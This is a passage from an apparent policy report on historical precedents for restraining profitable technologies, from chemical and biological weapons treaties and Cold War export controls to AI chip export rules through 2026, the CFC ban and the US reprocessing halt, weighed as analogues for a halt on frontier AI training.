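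Neither record proves much, because a company may never learn that it has lost a secret, or may keep quiet about it. A government that wanted nerve gas would also probably not make it at a declared plant. Still, the predicted damage to American industry did not appear, and companies that had feared inspections came to tolerate them.

The convention has failed most clearly in Syria. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but the Assad government withheld part of it and went on using chemical weapons. By March 2026, according to the OPCW, 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declarations were still open, and more than 100 sites might have played a part in the programme. That January, inspectors visited a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but were told that someone had sent them to a scrapyard a month earlier. Better access to commercial factories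 would not have solved this, because Syria ran the programme through its military and a state research centre.

### How little the treaty forbade

The world's chemical industry produces more than $3 trillion of goods a year, and the convention forbids almost none of that output. Even the few Schedule 1 chemicals with civilian uses remain available in small amounts. A country may hold up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection. The rules delayed shipments of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need for medical tests, so members changed them in 1999 to let tiny quantities through faster.

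Even if the treaty had destroyed a market worth $1 billion a year, which is surely an overestimate, the loss would be about 0.03% of the industry's output. Compliance costs add to that loss, but they are also small. The treaty shows that a huge industry will accept inspections when they cost it little.

But a chemical treaty comparable to a halt on frontier AI training would have let companies keep selling their existing chemicals while forbidding them to develop better ones. Webber's association would probably not have written a letter supporting such a treaty.

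### The biological protocol that failed

Governments also banned biological weapons but failed to agree on inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention contains a purpose-based rule much like the chemical one, but it created no inspectorate. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to some declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said further changes could not fix it. Other governments saw little point in continuing without the Americans.

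Commercial secrecy was one reason American drug companies strongly opposed routine visits by inspectors. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe, which a thief could take away on a swab and grow. The companies' association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention four years earlier. The companies were willing to accept inspections in principle, but objected when the inspections came closer to what they sold. Microbes are also difficult to inspect for, because a small sample can grow into a large stock within days, so inspectors cannot rely on large quantities to identify the important sites.

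The American government had its own reasons. It ran the world's largest biodefence programme, which studied germs to protect people against them. Declarations and visits might have exposed the programme's weaknesses or made it look like a weapons programme. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that officials had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and worked on a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government considered these projects defensive and lawful, but other countries might have disagreed.

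Export controls were another obstacle. Iran and several other countries wanted the protocol to loosen the Australia Group's restrictions on biological equipment, and the United States refused. American officials also doubted that the inspections would catch anyone, because a vaccine plant could make weapons and clean up before a visit.

These reasons are hard to separate, since a government that disliked the protocol could use all of them at once. Secrecy probably mattered less than the American companies' opposition suggests. The draft already gave hosts broad control over access, and European governments with large drug industries of their own were willing to accept it. Doubts about verification mattered more, because an official who expects inspections to catch nobody has no reason to risk even a minor trade secret or reveal any part of a biodefence programme.

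### Did limited military value make the difference?

Chemical weapons were also easier to give up than many other weapons. Wind can blow gas back over the army that released it, and soldiers with masks and protective suits can keep fighting, though more slowly. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons for deterrence. The United States had begun to destroy its old chemical stocks before negotiators finished the treaty, and in 1990 it and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production. In the two-state game, m was small for the countries that mattered most, and so was the forbidden part of c.

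But chemical weapons still worked against people without protection, and some governments evidently thought they were worth having. Iraq used them effectively against Iranian troops and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s, and Syria later used them against its own towns. Egypt and North Korea have never signed the treaty, and Israel signed but has not ratified it. Their reasons appear to be military and political, and Egypt links its position to Israel's nuclear weapons. No country seems to have stayed out to protect its chemical industry, and the largest producers, including China, the United States, Germany, Japan and India, have all joined.

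Limited military value cannot be the whole explanation, because germ weapons had limited military value too. President Nixon gave up the American germ weapons programme in 1969, three years before the biological treaty. Low military value may have helped governments ban both kinds of weapon, but only the chemical ban came with inspectors. Chemical inspections were easier to design, since large chemical weapons programmes need tonnes of material and leave traces. Companies had also spent more than a decade helping to make the inspections tolerable.

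## Did export controls survive commercial pressure?

The Australia Group, whose restrictions helped defeat the biological weapons protocol, is an export-control regime with no treaty or inspectors. Western governments have run such regimes since the late 1940s. These regimes are the closest precedent for the controls on AI chips, the main restraint on AI that any government has tried.

### How a regime works

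Suppose a German company receives a foreign order for a large fermenter, a tank for growing microbes. Fermenters are on the Australia Group's common list, and Germany has written the list into its own law, so the company needs a licence. Officials look at the buyer and the stated use, and refuse the licence if they suspect a weapons programme. Germany then tells the other members about the refusal. If the buyer tries a French company next, France should consult Germany before approving the sale.

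Export control regimes usually have no inspections and no penalties for members, so a government that grants licences too freely risks little more than complaints, although a company that exports without a licence can be prosecuted at home. The regimes also work by consensus, so a single member can block an addition to the list of controlled goods.

| | Purpose | Members | Freedom to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
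| **Cocom** (1949–1994) | Keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc and China | 17: NATO without Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | Low: any member could veto another's sale of a listed item |
| **Nuclear Suppliers Group** (1975) | Keep nuclear trade from helping weapons programmes | 48, including Russia and China | Medium: shared conditions of supply, and consultation before a sale that another member has refused |
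| **Australia Group** (1985) | Keep chemical and biological goods from weapons programmes | 42 countries and the EU, without Russia or China | Medium: consultation before a sale that another member has refused |
| **Wassenaar Arrangement** (1996) | Prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and related dual-use goods | 42, including Russia but not China | High: each government decides alone and reports some decisions afterwards |

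Cocom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the strictest of the four, but it still depended on exporters to describe their goods truthfully. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, in a deal worth about $17 million. It had told Japanese officials that the machines were simpler models. The other members learned of the sale only years later, from an informant.

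After the Soviet Union collapsed, Cocom's members no longer had a common enemy, and they closed the committee in 1994. Russia joined Cocom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which members agreed not to impede "bona fide civil transactions". Exporters gained a great deal from the end of Cocom's veto, but the end of the Cold War explains the change better than lobbying does.

From 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group required most buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. In 2008 it exempted India, a large potential customer that has nuclear weapons, after the United States pressed the other members to agree. Reactor companies hoped for billions of dollars in orders, and the American government wanted India as a partner against China. More than fifteen years later, American companies had still not built a reactor there but the partnership had lasted, so the strategic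 motive was probably stronger.

### High-performance computers

A supercomputer can simulate a nuclear explosion or forecast the weather. In the 1990s American officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Until early 1994, any machine above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer, and exporting it required special safeguards. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS, and in January 1996 it introduced a system that sorted countries into four tiers.

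The third tier contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Military buyers there needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS. The limit for civilian buyers was higher, and the government kept raising it:

| Decision | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
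| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. From August 2000 it applied to military buyers as well. In 2006 the government changed how it measured performance, which makes later limits hard to compare with earlier ones.

The main argument for raising the limits was that the old ones were unenforceable. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a study for the government, concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widely available to control, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. Buyers could also link several permitted computers into a more powerful one. By 1999 Apple was advertising its Power Mac G4 desktop as so fast that the government classed it as a weapon.

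Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, was unconvinced at first. In 1998 it found that the study had little evidence for its claim that exports of the machines could not be controlled, and had not examined what countries of concern could do with them. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, so foreign buyers had few other suppliers.

In 1996 Silicon Graphics, an American manufacturer, sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded by requiring companies to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. It also imposed a six-month wait before a higher limit could take effect.

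But in December 2000 the audit agency itself concluded that the control system was ineffective, largely because buyers could link smaller machines together. Lobbying by computer companies probably made the first increases in the limits come sooner than the evidence justified. The later increases would have been hard to avoid even without lobbying, because ordinary office computers were overtaking the limits.

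### Encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States classed most encryption software as a munition. A company could usually get quick approval to export it only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to try them all.

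By the mid-1990s, researchers could try every possible 40-bit key. In 1995 a French researcher used idle time on ordinary computers to break a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days. US software companies complained that export controls kept them from selling secure products to foreign banks and shops, while foreign rivals could sell them. A 1999 George Washington University study found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

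The government first tried a compromise. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials with legal authority to obtain the keys. Few customers wanted a product whose keys the American government could obtain. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

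In January 2000 the Commerce Department gave up most of its controls on encryption exports. Companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review. Some other encryption products still needed a licence if the buyer was a foreign government, and sales to countries under embargo were still banned.

Industry played a large part in this. More than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, and Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, wanted Silicon Valley's support. A federal appeals court had also ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech, although it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

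Security arguments also supported the change. A National Research Council committee had concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would help the country more than it hurt, since American companies and networks needed protection from spies and criminals. The technical reviews also let the NSA study products before they went abroad. Still, commercial pressure had a clearer effect on the encryption controls than on the computer limits, because the intelligence agencies lost access they valued.

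In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) advises caution about using encryption as a model for AI and argues that physical assets are far easier to govern than nonphysical ones. AI involves both kinds of asset. Chips are physical goods that officials can count, somewhat like the computers of the 1990s, but a trained model is a file that, once copied abroad, is as hard to recall as encryption software.

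### What did controls cost exporters?

The best-known estimate comes from *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a report by the US National Academies. It estimated that national security export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985 and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs. The largest item was $5.9 billion in lost sales to other non-Communist countries, compared with $1.4 billion in lost sales to Communist countries. Some customers in friendly countries bought elsewhere because they disliked the delays and the limits on resale.

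Together these lost sales equalled about 3% of American goods exports that year, and the full $9.3 billion was about 0.2% of the economy. The controls seriously hurt some companies but had little effect on the country as a whole.

Even these figures are uncertain. They relied heavily on a survey of about 170 companies. Most of these companies wanted looser controls, and they had to judge for themselves why they had lost a sale, so one that lost to a cheaper rival could blame the licence. The jobs figure also doesn't account for people who found other work. But the true cost could have been higher, because companies could not report orders that foreign customers never thought of placing with them.

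Estimates for encryption varied far more. The National Research Council's committee thought losses of a few hundred million dollars a year were plausible. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast losses of $35 billion to $96 billion over five years, or $7 billion to $19 billion a year. The higher forecast counted harm to the wider economy and assumed that online business would grow quickly and that the controls would hold it back.

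When AI chips are scarce, estimates based on lost sales to one country also overstate a company's total loss, because it can use much of the same manufacturing capacity to supply other customers. In May 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, wrote off $4.5 billion because of new restrictions on China and expected to lose another $8 billion in sales in the following quarter, but its total revenue rose that quarter.

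Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used share prices instead, and estimated in 2024 that export controls on China had reduced the market value of the affected American suppliers by about $130 billion. This method doesn't rely on what the companies say, but it measures what investors feared in the days after an announcement, which may not be what later happened.

### Tightening the controls on AI chips

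Kot recounts that since the 1990s the United States had approved dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would significantly help the Chinese military. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department largely abandoned this distinction for the most powerful AI chips and the equipment used to make advanced chips, with new rules that covered all of China.

Officials justified the export controls by citing the Chinese military's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, denied that the aim was to stifle China's economic modernisation, but some analysts thought it was. Both aims are strategic, and commercial lobbying doesn't explain either, because the chip companies stood to lose sales.

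Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits, much as computer makers had watched the MTOPS thresholds. In October 2023 the department revised the limits to close loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20.

The Biden administration's last and most ambitious step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with different rules for different groups of countries. It would also have controlled exports of the weights, or internal numbers, of closed AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

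Companies had 120 days to prepare for most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. In May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which industry and allied governments had protested. The bureau's official reason was nearly the same as the commercial objection. It said the rule was too complex and would "stymie American innovation", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

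### Selling chips for a share of the revenue

The Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then promised in July to grant licences. In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump offered to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in exchange for 25%.

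The government collects this 25% as an import tariff, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The chips go from Taiwan to the United States, where they incur the tariff, and then to China. This route may be a legal precaution, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, officials stopped presuming that they would refuse H200-class chips for buyers in China and began to judge each application separately. The exporter has to certify that:

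- the sales will not delay any order from an American customer;
- its shipments of that chip to China will total no more than half of its shipments to American customers;
- the buyer will screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave.

The rule's stated purpose is to preserve American leadership in AI. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's second-best chips will stay dependent on American technology and give less business to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Opponents reply that the chips will help China train better models in the meantime.

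Lobbying and strategy are hard to separate here. The change followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, described Nvidia and Huang as key drivers of the argument that selling chips to China was a good strategy. The argument could still be right, but the government had a financial reason to accept it.

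From December 2025 to May 2026, US officials approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, according to congressional figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Yet in July a senior Commerce official told Congress that very few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

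By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to rely less on American technology. It allowed only limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). In November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October. If that money had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. So either the estimate of the stockpile is too high or most of the chips are not included in that figure. Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips to China, without explaining why.

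### The rules before the Shenzhen summit

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. Quartz (2026) reported that some may have bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that such sales needed a licence, but let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had. Chinese companies could also rent computing power from a foreign data centre and train their models there.

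On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department acted against both practices. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H200 chips. Most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, also need a licence.

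The rule makes generous exceptions for commerce. American companies can supply their own data centres in the five countries without these licences, and the department exempted systems that online shops and social media companies use. The department also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, which was the part of American export policy closest to a limit on frontier models.

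The reasons for the timing are unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls and adds, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings with Chinese leaders, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), so the rule may also have been a bargaining move.

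Nvidia had also lost influence. Huang had resigned days earlier, after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Koren thought the scandal had weakened the case for selling to China. If so, the earlier policy had depended a good deal on Nvidia's standing in Washington.

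China promised "necessary measures" in response (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*), and the summit brought no breakthrough on chips. China has been able to resist American controls before. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a truce in which China eased its own restrictions on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. The commercial pressure came from China, the country the controls were aimed at.

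After four years of changes, the controls are looser for some chips and tighter for others. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards expansion, "in fits and starts". That seems fair for the list of restricted goods and countries, but less so for the H200, since only Beijing's reluctance kept hundreds of thousands of these chips out of China.

### Foreign suppliers

A control does little if the buyer can get the same product from someone else. If American companies give up $10 billion in sales and foreign suppliers replace 80% of them, the rival country goes without only $2 billion worth of goods. The American companies still lose the full $10 billion, and their foreign competitors gain $8 billion in sales that can help fund research.

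In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under the same strict export controls as weapons. A European manufacturer, now Thales Alenia Space, developed satellites that it marketed as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. Congress allowed looser rules in 2012.

Export controls hold up much better when a few friendly countries produce the entire supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial producer of the most advanced machines for printing chips. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some older equipment. China still accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, mostly of less advanced machines. The allies had agreed to protect the most important technology while continuing to sell much else.

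Export controls also give the rival a reason to build its own chip industry. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic chips had taken over much of the Chinese market by August 2026, when the first H200s arrived under Chinese import licences. Nvidia blames the controls for this. But Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022, and it kept limiting imports after Washington relaxed the rules, so selling China more American chips might not have prevented the shift.

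### Denying a rival and stopping at home

In the two-state game, a state that denies chips to its rival increases its relative advantage m and keeps most of the civilian value c, whereas a halt gives up both. A government can therefore present export controls to voters as a way of winning, and few voters will notice a missing product.

Export controls also have supporters in industry. If Chinese companies have fewer chips, American AI developers face weaker competition and may find it easier to buy chips themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued publicly for tighter controls since early 2025. His reasons concern national security, but the policy hurts Anthropic's Chinese rivals and does Anthropic little harm. A halt on frontier training would hurt Anthropic, its American competitors and Nvidia.

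Even so, those who lose from chip controls, mainly a handful of chip companies with plenty of other customers, have won several changes. They helped end the AI Diffusion Rule before it took effect and helped make H200 sales possible. A halt would face opposition from the same companies and from the AI developers who now support the controls.

The two policies also set very different thresholds. A Chinese company can rent about 760 H200s from a foreign data centre before the November rule's limit applies, and American companies can use as many chips as they can buy. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H200s could carry out 10²⁴ operations in less than six weeks. That is the most that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow in a single training run.

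## Has any profitable civilian activity been stopped?

Governments have stopped civilian activities that people expected to be profitable, but less often than they have imposed export controls. Those controls keep a product from a rival but let companies at home go on making it. The closest precedents for a halt on AI training are the bans on using nuclear explosions for engineering and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and a US decision in the 1970s not to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

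### Nuclear explosions for canals and gas wells

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission started Project Plowshare to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions. Hydrogen bombs release huge amounts of energy for their price, and engineers hoped to use them to dig harbours, break up ore and free natural gas from dense rock. Their most ambitious plan was to replace the Panama Canal with a sea-level one.

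None of this became a business. A presidential commission studied the canal for five years and reported in 1970 that nobody had yet shown that nuclear digging would work. Three experiments with gas companies between 1967 and 1973 increased the flow of gas, according to *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1996). But the gas contained a little radioactive tritium, and the public did not want it. By 1974 the gas work had cost about $82 million, and by one estimate 25 years of production would have earned back at most 40% of that. The programme ended in 1977 because industry was losing interest and the public was worried about the environment, according to *Nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes*.

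The Soviet program was much larger, with 122 nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988. More than half either mapped deep rock with seismic waves or hollowed out caverns in salt to store gas condensate, a liquid fuel. The Soviets also used nuclear explosions to close four runaway gas wells after all their other methods had failed. Nordyke thinks the storage caverns were quite valuable, although almost half of the salt cavities at two sites failed.

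These programmes made it harder to ban nuclear tests. Engineers wanted explosives that left less radioactivity, and learning to build those would also have taught them to build better weapons. Banning measuring instruments would not have solved this, because, according to Nordyke, designers might need only the size of the blast or a few specks of debris to know that a new idea had worked.

At talks in Geneva from 1958, American negotiators suggested that each side put some existing nuclear devices into a guarded stockpile and use only those. The Soviet Union wanted each side to show the other its blueprints and the inside of every device. The United States accepted this in 1961, even though it guarded its bomb designs closely. The talks collapsed a few months later, after the Soviet Union resumed weapons tests. A 1963 treaty then banned all nuclear explosions that spread radioactive debris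 across a border, which allowed small underground projects but probably not a canal.

Article V of the NPT promises countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of other countries' peaceful nuclear explosions, without discrimination, in return for the treaty's ban on their having nuclear explosives of any kind. This is an early example of benefit sharing, in which states accept limits on developing a technology in return for access to its benefits. The United States suggested the article to win over reluctant countries such as India, Argentina and Brazil, but none of the three signed at the time. Engineers studied using explosions for a canal in Thailand and for a project to let the Mediterranean into a desert basin in Egypt, but no country ever received an explosion under Article V.

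When test-ban talks resumed in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union had swapped positions on peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States had lost interest in them and wanted to ban them all, while the Soviet Union wanted an exception. Soviet negotiators informally suggested that the two countries design the devices together. That November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave way and offered to suspend peaceful explosions for as long as a test ban lasted. The talks failed for other reasons, so the Soviet programme continued for another decade.

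China revived the issue when new talks began in 1994, although it had never shown any interest in peaceful nuclear explosions before. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, quotes China's ambassador as arguing that a populous country short of energy and minerals "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". Most delegates assumed that China would eventually trade the demand for something it wanted more. Iran proposed allowing a peaceful explosion if four-fifths of the members agreed. Several governments liked this at first because they expected no request to win enough votes. They changed their minds after campaigners pointed out that weapons laboratories could use the clause to justify designing new devices.

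On 6 June 1996 China accepted a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, and Canada helped draft wording that let China say it had kept the option open. Under the final text, any member can ask a review conference to consider allowing such explosions. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and all the members would then have to agree again to amend the treaty, so in practice the ban is permanent.

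China gave up very little income, because it had no programme of peaceful nuclear explosions to close. It also had an economic reason to sign. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* describes economic development as Beijing's top priority and says this required a peaceful environment. The treaty has not entered into force, but no country has carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion since September 1988.

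### The American halt on reprocessing

For years American officials had assumed that companies would reprocess used reactor fuel and recycle the plutonium. India's nuclear test in 1974 made reprocessing look more dangerous. In October 1976, five days before an election, President Ford announced a delay in commercial reprocessing and said that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons "must take precedence over economic interests" (*Statement on Nuclear Policy*, 1976). He also asked all countries to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment plants for at least three years.

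After defeating Ford, Carter went further. In *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (Carter, 1977), he deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal money for a large, partly built plant at Barnwell, South Carolina.

*Fact Sheet* (Schleede, 1976), a draft for Ford's announcement, noted that supporters of reprocessing expected $18 billion in economic benefits from it by 2000. That is about $750 million a year, or 0.04% of the American economy in 1976. The owners of the Barnwell plant had the most to lose, because they had already spent about $270 million on it. Electricity companies lost much less, because they could run their reactors on fresh uranium and store the used fuel.

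The industry was already struggling. One small plant, at West Valley in New York, had closed in 1972 after six years. General Electric had built another in Illinois and then concluded it would not work. But Exxon still applied in 1976 for a licence to build a large plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*.

The halt was partly meant as an example to other countries. Schleede argued in the draft that they would doubt American warnings about plutonium if the United States went ahead with its own plants. But Carter asked France and West Germany only to stop selling new plants abroad, not to stop using the ones they already had, according to the newspaper article *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*. The request had some success, as both countries said in 1976–77 that they would stop exporting reprocessing plants, although West Germany kept its existing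 deal with Brazil.

Few governments agreed to give up reprocessing at home. Carter proposed an international study of the fuel cycle, which brought together 519 experts from 46 countries. Japan and Britain, which both had reprocessing plants, chaired the group on reprocessing, according to Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical work for the study. The final reports appeared in February 1980. *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980) describes how their recommendations differed from American policy. In March an official at the American nuclear regulator warned its commissioners that people were wrongly presenting the United States as agreeing with the conclusions (Hanrahan (1980), in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*).

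President Reagan lifted the deferral in October 1981 and left it to private companies to restart the industry, but none did. The nuclear industry's main lobby group had admitted that May that commercial reprocessing would lose money, and Barnwell closed in 1983 without ever processing commercial fuel. GAO, Congress's audit agency, blamed changing regulations and lower forecasts for nuclear power as well as the fear of nuclear weapons.

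The official halt lasted only five years, but American companies have still not returned to reprocessing. Disposing of used fuel without reprocessing it has had its own costs. A 1982 law required the government to open an underground store for used fuel by January 1998, but the project fell years behind schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Spent Fuel Temporary Storage Options*. The government has since paid electricity companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect their fuel. Reprocessing would not have avoided all of these problems, because it also leaves waste that needs disposal.

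Reprocessing used nuclear fuel shows that an activity can be hard to stop even when it loses money. French and Japanese studies both found that storing the fuel without reprocessing it would cost less, according to von Hippel's *The Costs and Benefits of Reprocessing*, but both countries continued. Governments had already built or planned the plants, and some had promised local communities that used fuel would not stay at the power stations. The world now has about 250 tons of separated civilian plutonium.

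### Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

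DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and its CFC sales were roughly $600 million a year, about 2% of its total sales. This suggests a world market of around $2.4 billion. Customers had more at stake than producers. An American lobby group said that $135 billion of equipment in the United States depended on CFCs.

The industry resisted further limits for years. DuPont had looked for CFC substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, because they would have cost several times as much and nobody would have bought them without regulation. In September 1986 the industry's lobby group accepted international limits on growth in production, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if governments created a market for them.

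In 1985 British scientists had reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. American companies also feared that Congress would regulate them but not their European competitors. And a ban would let DuPont sell new chemicals at higher prices than CFCs, which many firms could make. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered, but the prospect of these sales made the treaty far less threatening to DuPont, the largest producer.

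Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, richer countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of harm grew and substitutes improved, governments agreed to an almost complete ban, to take effect by 1996 in richer countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Governments therefore did not have to accept the full cost in 1987, when nobody was sure what would replace CFCs.

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were more than $1 trillion even if the United States cut its CFCs alone. The United States would therefore have gained by cutting them whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

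Other countries had less reason to join, so negotiators added trade penalties for non-members and a payment for joining. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992.

China and India initially refused to join the Montreal Protocol because substitutes for CFCs would cost them more. In 1990 the richer countries agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost, and both joined within two years. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion of spending. It is a real example of the payments possible in the two-state game, and the richer countries could afford it because the gains were much larger than the losses.

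Governments could also ask for exemptions for essential uses. They had to show that a use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and that no feasible alternative existed. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, which were still made with CFCs more than a decade after the 1996 deadline.

The Montreal Protocol's ban has mostly held. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers, although smugglers sold CFCs in the United States in the 1990s and Russia missed its deadline by several years. The protocol relies on governments to report their own production and has no inspectors like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But CFCs mix into the air, where they are easy to measure. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later they traced around half of the increase to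 eastern China. Emissions fell quickly after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for an AI treaty but warns that AI is a much larger industry. He compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia's shares. The comparison is a bit misleading, because a share price reflects all the future profits investors expect. Nvidia's sales were about $130 billion in its financial year to January 2025, or 13 times Scher's figure for CFCs. Market size is also not the best measure of what a ban takes away, since people who bought refrigerators could still keep their food cold without CFCs.

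### German factories after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles banned German military production but left the civilian industry that could do it. Vaynman and Volpe recount that Allied inspectors, who struggled to tell civilian from military work, had orders to separate general-use machinery from machinery built specially for weapons, such as lathes for gun barrels. Germany argued that it needed its factories to pay the reparations the Allies were demanding, and every factory the Allies closed would make Germany less able to pay them.

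In the end the Allies left much of Germany's stock of machine tools intact, and inspectors had to keep making surprise visits to check whether factories had gone back to making arms, as Rheinmetall and some others had.

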